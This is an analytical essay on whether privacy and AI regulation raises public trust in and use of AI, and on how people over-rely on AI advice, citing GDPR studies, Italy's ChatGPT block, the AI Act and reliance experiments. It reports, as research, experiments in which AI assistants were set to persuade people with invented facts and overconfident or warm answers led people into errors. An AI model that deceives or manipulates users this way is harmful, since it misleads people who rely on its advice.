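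The true effect on visits to the average website therefore probably lies between zero and a loss of 10%. Trust could still affect use, because a larger loss from weaker advertising could hide a small gain from trust. But the German researchers found hardly any effect on trust, so there is little reason to think that such a gain was large.

### Less tracking and more consent

The law did make websites somewhat more trustworthy. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026) estimate that it reduced the number of trackers by about four per website, or 14.8%, relative to the control group. (A tracker is a piece of code that records what visitors do, often for another company.) The reduction was greatest for trackers that collect and share personal data, and small for those used in advertising. Tracking still increased over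 time on all websites, but less where the GDPR applied, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. Other researchers, whose work Johnson reviews, found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies in May 2018 but returned to earlier levels within months.

Cutting four trackers from a website that would otherwise have had about 27 improves privacy, but visitors cannot see the change, and unless they know about it, they have no reason to trust the website more. In the used-car argument for regulation, buyers return to the market because they believe the inspector. The GDPR did some good, but most web users did not know about it.

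Clearer consent requests can also lead people to share more data. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022), in *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, ran an experiment at a large European telecommunications company. When the company asked customers for GDPR-compliant consent, more of them allowed it to use their data, though the increase varied by type of data. This is evidence that privacy rules need not be bad for business. The increase may reflect trust, or some customers may never have objected to sharing their data and agreed once the company asked them clearly.

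A German study from 2018, *Collecting survey and smartphone sensor data with an app*, offers similar evidence. The researchers invited about 4,300 people to share their location, their phone and messaging logs and other data through a consent process that complied with the GDPR. About 650 took part, a rate as high as in studies that had asked for much less. So a detailed consent request evidently doesn't have to deter people. But the researchers compared their results with other studies rather than randomly varying the consent process, so they cannot show that the GDPR made anyone more willing to share data.

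Other people used their new rights to share less data. Aridor, Che and Salz (2020) found in *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation* that some users of travel websites opted out of data collection altogether. A law that lets people refuse tracking can increase use of a service without increasing trust, because someone who distrusts the company can now use its website while sharing less data.

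### How far the GDPR is a guide to AI

The German experiment probably carries over to AI better than the studies of website traffic do. Most people in the Melbourne survey said that laws or policies on AI would make them more willing to trust it, but when people in the experiment read about an actual law, their trust hardly changed. If an AI law had the same effect, 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and each extra point of trust made a person 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, publicity for the law would add only 0.4 percentage points of use among the people it reached. It might not reach many, since most people in the Melbourne survey knew of no AI law in their own country.

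The losses of 5% to 10% are a poor guide to how AI regulation would affect use. Many websites depend on targeted advertising to bring in visitors, and the GDPR restricted the data used to target it. By contrast, people who use a chatbot every day usually open it directly, and many workers use AI tools their employer has bought. AI rules can reduce use in other ways, such as by delaying products, but the GDPR studies provide no basis for estimating those effects.

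Most Europeans were also already online in 2018, so a reassuring law could bring in few new users, whereas two thirds of people in the EU had not recently used generative AI in 2025. Visiting a website is also much less risky than relying on AI for a medical diagnosis. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has lawyers who know which rules apply and can ask for proof of compliance, so regulation could reassure it even though the GDPR did not reassure ordinary web users.

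Supporters of regulation can also argue that the GDPR never got a fair test. Johnson reports that most companies in surveys admitted they were not fully compliant when the law took effect. Regulators complained that websites were loading cookies, the small files that identify visitors, before asking for consent. But they did not fine the industry until the end of 2020, so people had some reason to expect little from the law in 2018. The same could happen with AI, since a government can pass a law long before its regulators have the staff and experience to enforce it.

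## AI use in Europe around Italy's ChatGPT block and the AI Act

In spring 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority enforced the GDPR against it and then let it return on conditions. If official scrutiny makes people trust AI, and trust makes them use it, more Italians should have used ChatGPT after its return than if the authority had never intervened.

### The order and the conditions for return

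On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four problems the Garante found. OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. The order covered data processing rather than access, but OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

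On 12 April the authority announced what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. Its press release, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), contains these deadlines:

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a clear privacy notice and ask users their age; base training on consent or legitimate interest; let people correct or delete false information and object to the use of their data |
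| 15 May | Run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet about the use of personal data for training |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying users' ages |
| 30 September | Have age verification working |

ChatGPT became available again on 28 April (Fortune (2023)).

The authority let ChatGPT return in April 2023 without certifying that it was lawful or safe, and continued its investigation. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*), almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT's return was therefore a fairly weak form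 of clearance, although OpenAI had to make real changes to get it.

### What happened to developers' work

Economists have studied the block mainly through GitHub, which records when developers are active and often where they live. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France just before and after the block. They concluded that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days.

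That result covers only releases (finished versions of software that others can download) by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users made a release on a given day, and the block lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. It found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days of the block. Users with newer accounts became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing down less experienced programmers.

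In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and estimated that the ChatGPT block reduced coding activity in Italy by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts.

The two teams disagree even about whether beginners gained or lost. Bonabi and colleagues found a drop of about 8% in the first week, so the disagreement isn't explained by their having studied the whole block rather than its first days. They measured how much people did, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly measured whether people did anything at all. The teams also used different comparison countries and definitions of a beginner. Such choices can change whether the result is a gain or a loss, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

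### Looking for a way around the block

Some Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT by looking for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make someone appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control built from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 0-to-100 scale. The gap averaged 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%.

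After the authority told the public that ChatGPT broke privacy law, these people searched for ways around the block. This is slight evidence against the trust premise, because if official approval raises use, an official warning should lower it. But the search data don't show how many people did this, and they leave out anyone who took the warning seriously and stayed away. People willing to set up a VPN to reach a chatbot are also unlikely to be waiting for a regulator's approval.

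### Did clearance raise use above its earlier path?

The best available evidence on the weeks after ChatGPT's return is again about coding. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that coding activity in Italy was then 0.7% below what it would have been without the block, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Activity returned to roughly its earlier path and did not rise above it.

This is very weak evidence about how much Italians used ChatGPT. Losing the service cut coding activity by 6.4%, so if activity moves in proportion to use, a 20% rise in use would have added only about 1.3% (0.20 × 6.4 = 1.3). Use would have had to rise by about 80% for the gain in coding to reach the margin of error (0.80 × 6.4 = 5.1), so these figures could easily hide a large effect of clearance.

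Bonabi and colleagues found one measure, knowledge sharing, that was 9.6% higher after ChatGPT returned than before the block. It covers developers' reviews, discussions and reports of problems. They suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for helping others. If so, losing it should have reduced knowledge sharing, but knowledge sharing didn't fall significantly during the block. Most of the later rise came in the last two of the four weeks after the return, and only one of those weeks is significant by itself. The rise could be due to chance, and knowledge sharing isn't a measure of trust or of ChatGPT use in any case.

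Visits to ChatGPT would be a better measure, but only with a comparison group. Similarweb estimates that worldwide visits peaked at 1.8 billion in May 2023, the first full month after the service returned to Italy, and fell to 1.4 billion in August. Italian visits might well have followed the same pattern even if the authority had done nothing. A researcher could compare them with visits from France and Spain, where the service never stopped. Even a rise relative to those countries might be due to a month of publicity, which can make people curious about a product without making them trust it.

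### The AI Act and the rise in firms' use

The AI Act applies to the whole EU and is meant to last, so in principle it is a better test than a four-week block in one country. The table shows the Act's early history alongside Eurostat's figures on AI use in firms with at least ten employees, which national statistical offices collect in the first quarter of each year.

| Year | Firms using AI | Events in the life of the Act |
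|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | The Commission proposes it (April) |
| 2023 | 8.1% | Negotiators agree on its content (December) |
| 2024 | 13.5% | It enters into force (August) |
| 2025 | 20.0% | Bans on some uses and a duty to ensure AI literacy apply (February), followed by duties for makers of general-purpose models (August) |

Firms' use of AI rose by 5.4 percentage points between early 2023 and early 2024, before the Act was law, and by 6.5 points in the survey after it entered into force. The Act may not explain the second increase, which was smaller relative to the starting level (48%, compared with 67%). Bick and colleagues note that part of it could come from a change in the survey question. In 2025 Eurostat added a category for tools that generate pictures, video or sound, so a firm that used only an image generator would have counted as a user that year but not in 2024.

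Firms may have reacted to the Act before it applied. Some might have felt safer investing knowing that rules were coming, and others might have put off a purchase until they knew what the rules would cost. Without a similar group of firms that did not expect the Act, nobody can tell how many did either. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an obvious alternative explanation for the timing, since adoption rose quickly over the next year or so.

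The differences between EU countries are also far too big for a single EU-wide law to explain. In early 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI, compared with fewer than 10% in Bulgaria, Greece, Poland and Romania. Bick and colleagues report that the standard deviation across countries doubled from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, and that the early leaders tended to pull further ahead.

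Workers' use varied just as widely before the Act was in force. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Use was most common in occupations whose tasks suit AI, especially among graduates and people who had a say in decisions at work.

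### The part of the Act that has not started

Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, still do not apply in December 2026. They are the part of the Act that most resembles the inspector in the used-car argument. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems used in eight listed areas, such as hiring and education, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

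In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, and the EU adopted it the following summer. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

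Besides moving dates, the amendments simplify obligations for smaller organisations and expand the restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Some critics wanted much deeper cuts. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

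Because of the delay, neither side can yet cite experience as support. A hospital or employer that buys a high-risk system in 2026 gets little of the assurance the Act is supposed to provide, and its supplier does not yet have to bear most of the cost. Any effect on use so far must come from the smaller parts of the Act already in force or from what firms expect. Researchers may get a better test after December 2027, because the requirements will apply to some kinds of AI about eight months before others. For example, they could compare changes in the use of hiring software and of AI in medical devices, though the two markets might have diverged anyway.

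### Why Americans use AI more at work

Early in 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. The European figures ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. The AI Act covers five of the six countries and the United States has no equivalent, but that difference alone does not show that regulation caused the gap.

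Bick and colleagues looked for other explanations with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which divides a gap between two groups into a part due to their composition and a remainder. Here is an invented example in which the only relevant characteristic is whether someone works in an office:

| | United States | European country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in offices | 60% | 40% |
| AI use among office workers | 60% | 50% |
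| AI use among other workers | 20% | 15% |
| AI use among all workers | 44% | 29% |

The gap in AI use is 15 points. In the United States, office workers are 40 points more likely than others to use AI, so Europe's 20-point lower share of office workers accounts for the explained part, 8 points (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). The other 7 points arise because Europeans use AI less than Americans in the same kind of job (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.07).

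In the real data, pooled from surveys in 2025 and 2026, the average gap was 10.9 points. Education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 55% of it. About two thirds of that 55% came from occupation, industry and firm size, and the rest from demographics. In Sweden, the six characteristics together accounted for the whole gap.

The researchers then added to the model whether a worker's employer encouraged AI use. The expanded model accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. Within each country, the other characteristics explained 16% to 19% of the variation in individuals' AI use, and adding encouragement raised this to between 42% and 47%.

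Britain's result weakens the case for blaming the AI Act. Britain is outside the EU, yet the unexplained share of its gap was the largest. If the Act held workers back in some way unrelated to their jobs or employers, the unexplained share would probably be larger in the EU countries. But one country is a weak comparison group, and Britain kept most of the GDPR.

### What the decomposition leaves open

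Regulation could still cause much of the gap, because it may be one reason European employers encourage AI less. A manager in Milan might say nothing to staff about AI because the company's lawyer is worried about the GDPR. The decomposition would then attribute the law's effect to a lack of encouragement.

This effect could be large enough to matter. If encouragement causes the 37-point difference in use among workers without AI tools or training, a law that cut the share of these workers who receive encouragement from 40% to 30% would lower their use by 3.7 points (0.10 × 0.37 = 0.037). The decomposition would count the whole drop as an effect of encouragement and none of it as an effect of the law.

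Trust could work the same way. Managers who trust AI are probably more willing to recommend it, and workers who trust it may be more likely to notice or remember the recommendation. Causation may also run in reverse, if managers start to encourage AI after seeing that many workers already use it. Bick and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational.

They favour management as the explanation. Firms that reward good performance and deal with poor performance are more likely to encourage AI use and provide tools. A worker whose firm scored one standard deviation higher on these practices was 9.6 points more likely to use AI, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for encouragement, tools and training. Henseke puts more weight on workers' skills, their tasks and how much say they have in decisions. He cites research suggesting that workers are more likely to trust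 and use a new technology if they helped introduce it. If so, employers may be able to raise trust in ways that a law can't.

The growth in use between the two surveys also leaves it unclear whether European law slowed adoption. From mid-2025 to early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. By difference-in-differences, being in Europe would have reduced growth by 2.5 to 3.5 points. But these three countries also started with the lowest use, and even within the EU, where the law is the same, places that start behind have tended to fall further behind.

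### Products that arrived late

European rules can lower AI use directly if companies keep their products out of Europe. Google's chatbot Bard and Anthropic's Claude both launched a few weeks before the Italian block, and Kreitmeir and Raschky assumed that Italians could switch to them. Bonabi and colleagues, citing news reports, found that Bard did not reach the EU until 13 July 2023, about four months after its launch, and that Claude did not arrive until May 2024, about fourteen months after its launch.

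AI Act obligations cannot have caused either delay, since both products arrived before the Act entered into force. Privacy law is a more likely cause, given what had just happened to OpenAI in Italy, but a young company may also launch at home first because it is short of staff or computing power. In June 2024 Apple explicitly cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, as its reason for holding back its new AI features from EU users. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

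The absence of a chatbot reduces overall AI use only if people don't use another one instead. Suppose 6% of adults would use a chatbot that is not yet available, and two thirds of them use a rival while they wait. The delay then lowers overall AI use by 2 percentage points, and the loss mostly ends when the chatbot arrives. The loss was probably smaller for Bard and Claude, because ChatGPT was available throughout, except for four weeks in Italy.

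Late launches therefore can't explain much of the gap in AI use at work in 2026. Bick and colleagues note that the main chatbots now cost about the same in Europe and the United States, and that basic versions are free in every country they surveyed. An early delay could have had some lasting effect, for example if American firms began experimenting sooner. Delays could also matter more for developers who want the newest tools, because those who get each new tool a few months late are always working with an older one.

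### Telling people about the rules

Randomised experiments can avoid most of these problems. The best-known one on information about AI rules is from 2019, well before ChatGPT. Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States about their plans, after showing proposed AI regulations to a randomly chosen group of them. Managers who had read about regulation were generally less willing to adopt AI.

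This is the opposite of what the trust premise predicts, but managers would be expected to react badly because they would have to pay for compliance, whereas a patient or a customer gets the protection free. Managers could have trusted AI more and still been less willing to adopt it, if the extra trust was worth less to them than the expected cost. They were also reporting what they intended to do under hypothetical rules, at a time when few of them could have used anything like a modern chatbot.

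The German experiment on the GDPR, which is more relevant to the public's side of the argument, found almost no effect on trust. But it concerned Google and Facebook, which most people already knew well. People may react differently when told that an unfamiliar medical AI has passed an inspection.

A better experiment would offer people a real AI tool, truthfully tell a random half of them that it complies with the AI Act, and record everyone's trust and use over the following months. If this information raised trust but not use, that would cast doubt on the idea that trust increases use. If it changed neither, it would have failed to raise trust, and the experiment would not test whether trust affects use.

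Such an experiment would have to be large. If a third of people would use the tool without the statement, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point increase. They would need about 35,000 in each half to detect a 1-point increase, which may be more realistic given how few Europeans avoid AI mainly because of privacy.

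## What calibrated reliance requires that a trust survey cannot show

If telling people that an AI tool complies with the law made them trust it more, the added trust would help someone who keeps rejecting good advice and harm someone who already accepts bad advice. To tell these two people apart, researchers have to know whether the AI was right and whether the person would have been right alone, and trust surveys don't measure either.

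### Two measures and 100 decisions

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both cover decisions in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person holds firm / cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

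Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance.

Suppose four people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions and see an AI's advice after giving a first answer. For each of them, both the person and the AI are right in 50 cases, only the AI is right in 30, only the person is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. If people keep every answer that the AI agrees with, then

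correct decisions = 50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance

Ana always follows the AI. Ben follows it in half of the cases where only the AI is right and half of the cases where only he is right. Clara follows it in 24 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own answer in 8 of the 10 where only she is right. Dev follows the AI as often as Clara does but picks the cases at random.

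| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Follows the AI when they disagree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 0% | 40 of 40 | 80 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 20 of 40 | 70 |
| Clara | 80% | 80% | 26 of 40 | 82 |
| Dev | 65% | 35% | 26 of 40 | 73 on average |

Clara does best, although she follows the AI less than Ana does. A trust score would not show this. Even if stated trust matched behaviour perfectly, which it is far from doing in experiments, Ana would score highest and Clara would score the same as Dev.

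When people can't tell good advice from bad, their two percentages add up to 100, as Ana's, Ben's and Dev's do. Clara's add up to 160 because she has some ability to tell them apart. People without that ability would gain from more trust in this example, because the AI is right in three quarters of the disagreements. Each time the share of advice they follow rises by 10 percentage points, they make two more correct decisions. But if the AI were right in 10 of the disagreements and the person in 30, the same increase would lead to two fewer correct decisions. Whether more trust improves decisions therefore depends on the quality of the system, which a survey of the public does not measure.

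Scepticism does not always lead to more correct decisions either. If the AI improved until it was right in 38 of the 40 disagreements, Ana would make 88 correct decisions, while Clara would still make 82 if her two percentages stayed the same. Clara would do better to save her doubts for decisions where a mistake is serious.

Both measures require a first answer, which someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not have. Committing to an answer may also make people in experiments more independent than they normally are. Neither measure covers the 10 cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, where the best response is to look elsewhere or admit ignorance.

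### Assistants with a record of being wrong

People could manage without judging each answer if they learned which systems to rely on. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November 2026. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants adopted its answer in the fifth conversation, depending on whether they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

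| Last question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

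People who received feedback relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. Even those who had just seen it fail four times out of four usually followed it when they were unsure of the answer.

On the questions that participants had confidently got right, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so the share who resisted directly measures relative self-reliance. Feedback raised this share from 52% to 79% when the assistant had always been wrong, but lowered it from 62% to 33% when the assistant had always been right. Each of these groups had only about 50 people. A good record shows how reliable an adviser is on average, so it is quite reasonable to follow one that has just been right four times, but the record doesn't help people tell when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

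Participants also rated the assistants from 1 to 7. Those who received feedback gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 for reliability, yet 61% of them had adopted its last answer. Those without feedback rated how often each assistant said incorrect things, giving the always-right one 3.0 and the other two 4.0. They had noticed some errors, then, but couldn't distinguish an assistant that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time, and they followed all three about equally. People can evidently report in a survey that an assistant makes mistakes and still take its advice.

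In another experiment, participants talked to either an AI adviser or a human one. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people learn of errors. If so, these participants did not need a campaign to raise their trust.

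Participants' own knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. When they were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. But people mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest.

These were harsh tests. The researchers instructed the assistants to persuade and allowed them to invent facts. Most participants were students with no financial reason to be right, and a real assistant is seldom wrong four times in a row. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because someone who asks for advice about a diet or a career may not learn for years whether it was good, if ever.

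### Answers that people accept without thinking

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When they chose to consult it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they had only a slight ability to tell the two apart.

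In this experiment, people who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A trust survey therefore contains some information about reliance, but the survey alone could not have shown that high trust was partly a sign of overreliance.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in five experiments that AI advice can also stop people from admitting ignorance. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. When no money was at stake, people without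 AI declined 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined 1% to 6%. In the experiment that also measured confidence, AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

Stronger models got most of these questions right, so the experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often they receive it. In the experiments, people who would have said "I don't know" ended up with a false belief. The two measures of reliance miss this harm because these people had no first answer to change.

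### Checking in real conversations

People with real questions may be more careful than participants in an experiment. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations that users had shared, the latest from October 2025. They used a language model to classify what each user wrote next. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer, and the rest carried on without doing either.

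This does not mean that 71% of the replies were careless, because carrying on is the right response to a good answer and the records do not show which answers were good. Users may also have checked elsewhere before replying. But some of the 28.7% hardly counts as checking, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system again.

Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than writing help (5%), perhaps because people can see when a technical fix hasn't worked.

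The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, a ratio of 24 to 1. Biswas and Lin found that their method sometimes counted other phrases as appeals to authority, and correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The released records also omit some links that users could see. Still, when an answer mentions "research" without naming any, readers cannot find out whether the research exists.

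*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and let participants look anything up. The correct answers were known, and the study recorded which websites participants visited. Some people checked every time and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the particular answer. Neither habit is calibrated, because people who never check accept every mistake and people who always check spend as much effort on good answers as on bad ones.

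Participants who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who use each one. The researchers did randomly vary the chatbot's manner, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when it was warm. A warm manner can therefore increase over-reliance without any change in accuracy.

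### What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

An intervention improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Feedback combined with money has the clearest record of doing this. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They followed 92% of the chatbot's right answers, compared with 88% in the control group, but still followed 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80%. Their gap was 34 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the control group.

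The experiment cannot show how much of this came from feedback and how much from the bonus. Money probably helped, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who stood to win or lose 10 cents per question asked for AI advice less often and answered correctly more often (17% against 10%). But these people still almost never admitted that they didn't know.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who checked an AI's sources became better at judging when to rely on its answers, though they still relied on some wrong ones. The mere presence of sources also made answers seem more credible. Other studies have found that people often don't click on links, so unread sources can raise trust in wrong answers as easily as in right ones.

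Warren and colleagues' own experiment, with 5,151 people, tested sources and several ways of showing an AI's confidence, including percentages and labels. These had a small effect on people's first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was correct. The experiment measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they acted on them. In interviews, people disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and one assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked its work.

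Uncertainty wording can help only if a system uses it more often when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong confidence were wrong, and that its confidently worded answers were only slightly more accurate than the others. For two Llama models, wording had no significant relation to accuracy. Newer models may be better calibrated. But even accurate signals of doubt can make people more cautious about answers in general. In one study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

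Explanations mostly seem to make people follow AI advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed the factors behind the advice. The same explanations lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Suppose they moved Ben's relative AI reliance from 50% to 67% and his relative self-reliance from 50% to 37%. His correct decisions would rise from 70 to about 74, mainly because the AI is usually right when they disagree. His ability to tell good advice from bad would hardly have changed.

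Something similar probably happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. Their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without (40%). A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly change people's performance. Even obvious flaws in an explanation may not improve accuracy. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), self-contradictory explanations made people less confident in their answers but did not change how many they got right.

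Prompts to decide first have better support. They are a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, along with second opinions and explanations that lead people through a deduction. They report no clear effect from displays of the AI's uncertainty or from explanations based on examples or factors. Most of the studies they reviewed used novices, who may have had little knowledge to draw on when asked to think harder. Cognitive forcing also takes effort, so people may switch it off if they can.

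Making people ask for AI advice, instead of showing it automatically, is unlikely to be enough to produce calibrated reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues tried both, and people with access to AI almost never said "I don't know" in either case.

### The case for aiming at trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that the goal should be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, rather than to rebuild trust. A rise in average trust may therefore be good or bad. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. For O'Neill, trustworthiness means being competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. An institution can work on these qualities and give people evidence of them, but people decide for themselves whether to trust it. The evidence has to be usable, so publishing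 thousands of pages that nobody can assess does not count. One of her examples is a shop that lets customers return socks without questions, which gives it a reason to sell good socks and shows customers that it expects few returns.

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt similarly argue that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and that the EU oversimplifies how trust arises. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, they conclude that it is uncertain whether the law will produce trust. They also warn that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems are. A patient may distrust an excellent system because of a scandal elsewhere, or trust a poor one because it carries an official mark.

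Supporters of regulation can reply with the used-car argument that people who can't judge quality themselves need a competent inspector. The experiments in which participants got no feedback strengthen this reply, because they suggest that people may learn little about a system's reliability even from repeated use.

The reply is a good one, but it supports only assurance that depends on the quality of the product. Suppose two AI systems are equally common. One is the system from the earlier example, which is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and the other is right in only 10 of them. Users can't tell the systems or their answers apart:

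| | Correct decisions with the good system | Correct decisions with the bad system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow half of the advice | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Users follow all of the advice | 80 | 60 | 70 |

A campaign that persuaded everyone to follow all of the advice would leave the average at 70. If an inspector removed the bad system and told nobody, people who already followed all of the advice would rise to 80, but those who followed half would stay at 70. They would gain only if they learned of the inspection and believed it. More trust would therefore raise the average, but only after the bad system had been removed.

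An official mark, like a good track record, describes a product as a whole. It can justify relying on the system more, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with good reason to trust an assistant were the most easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

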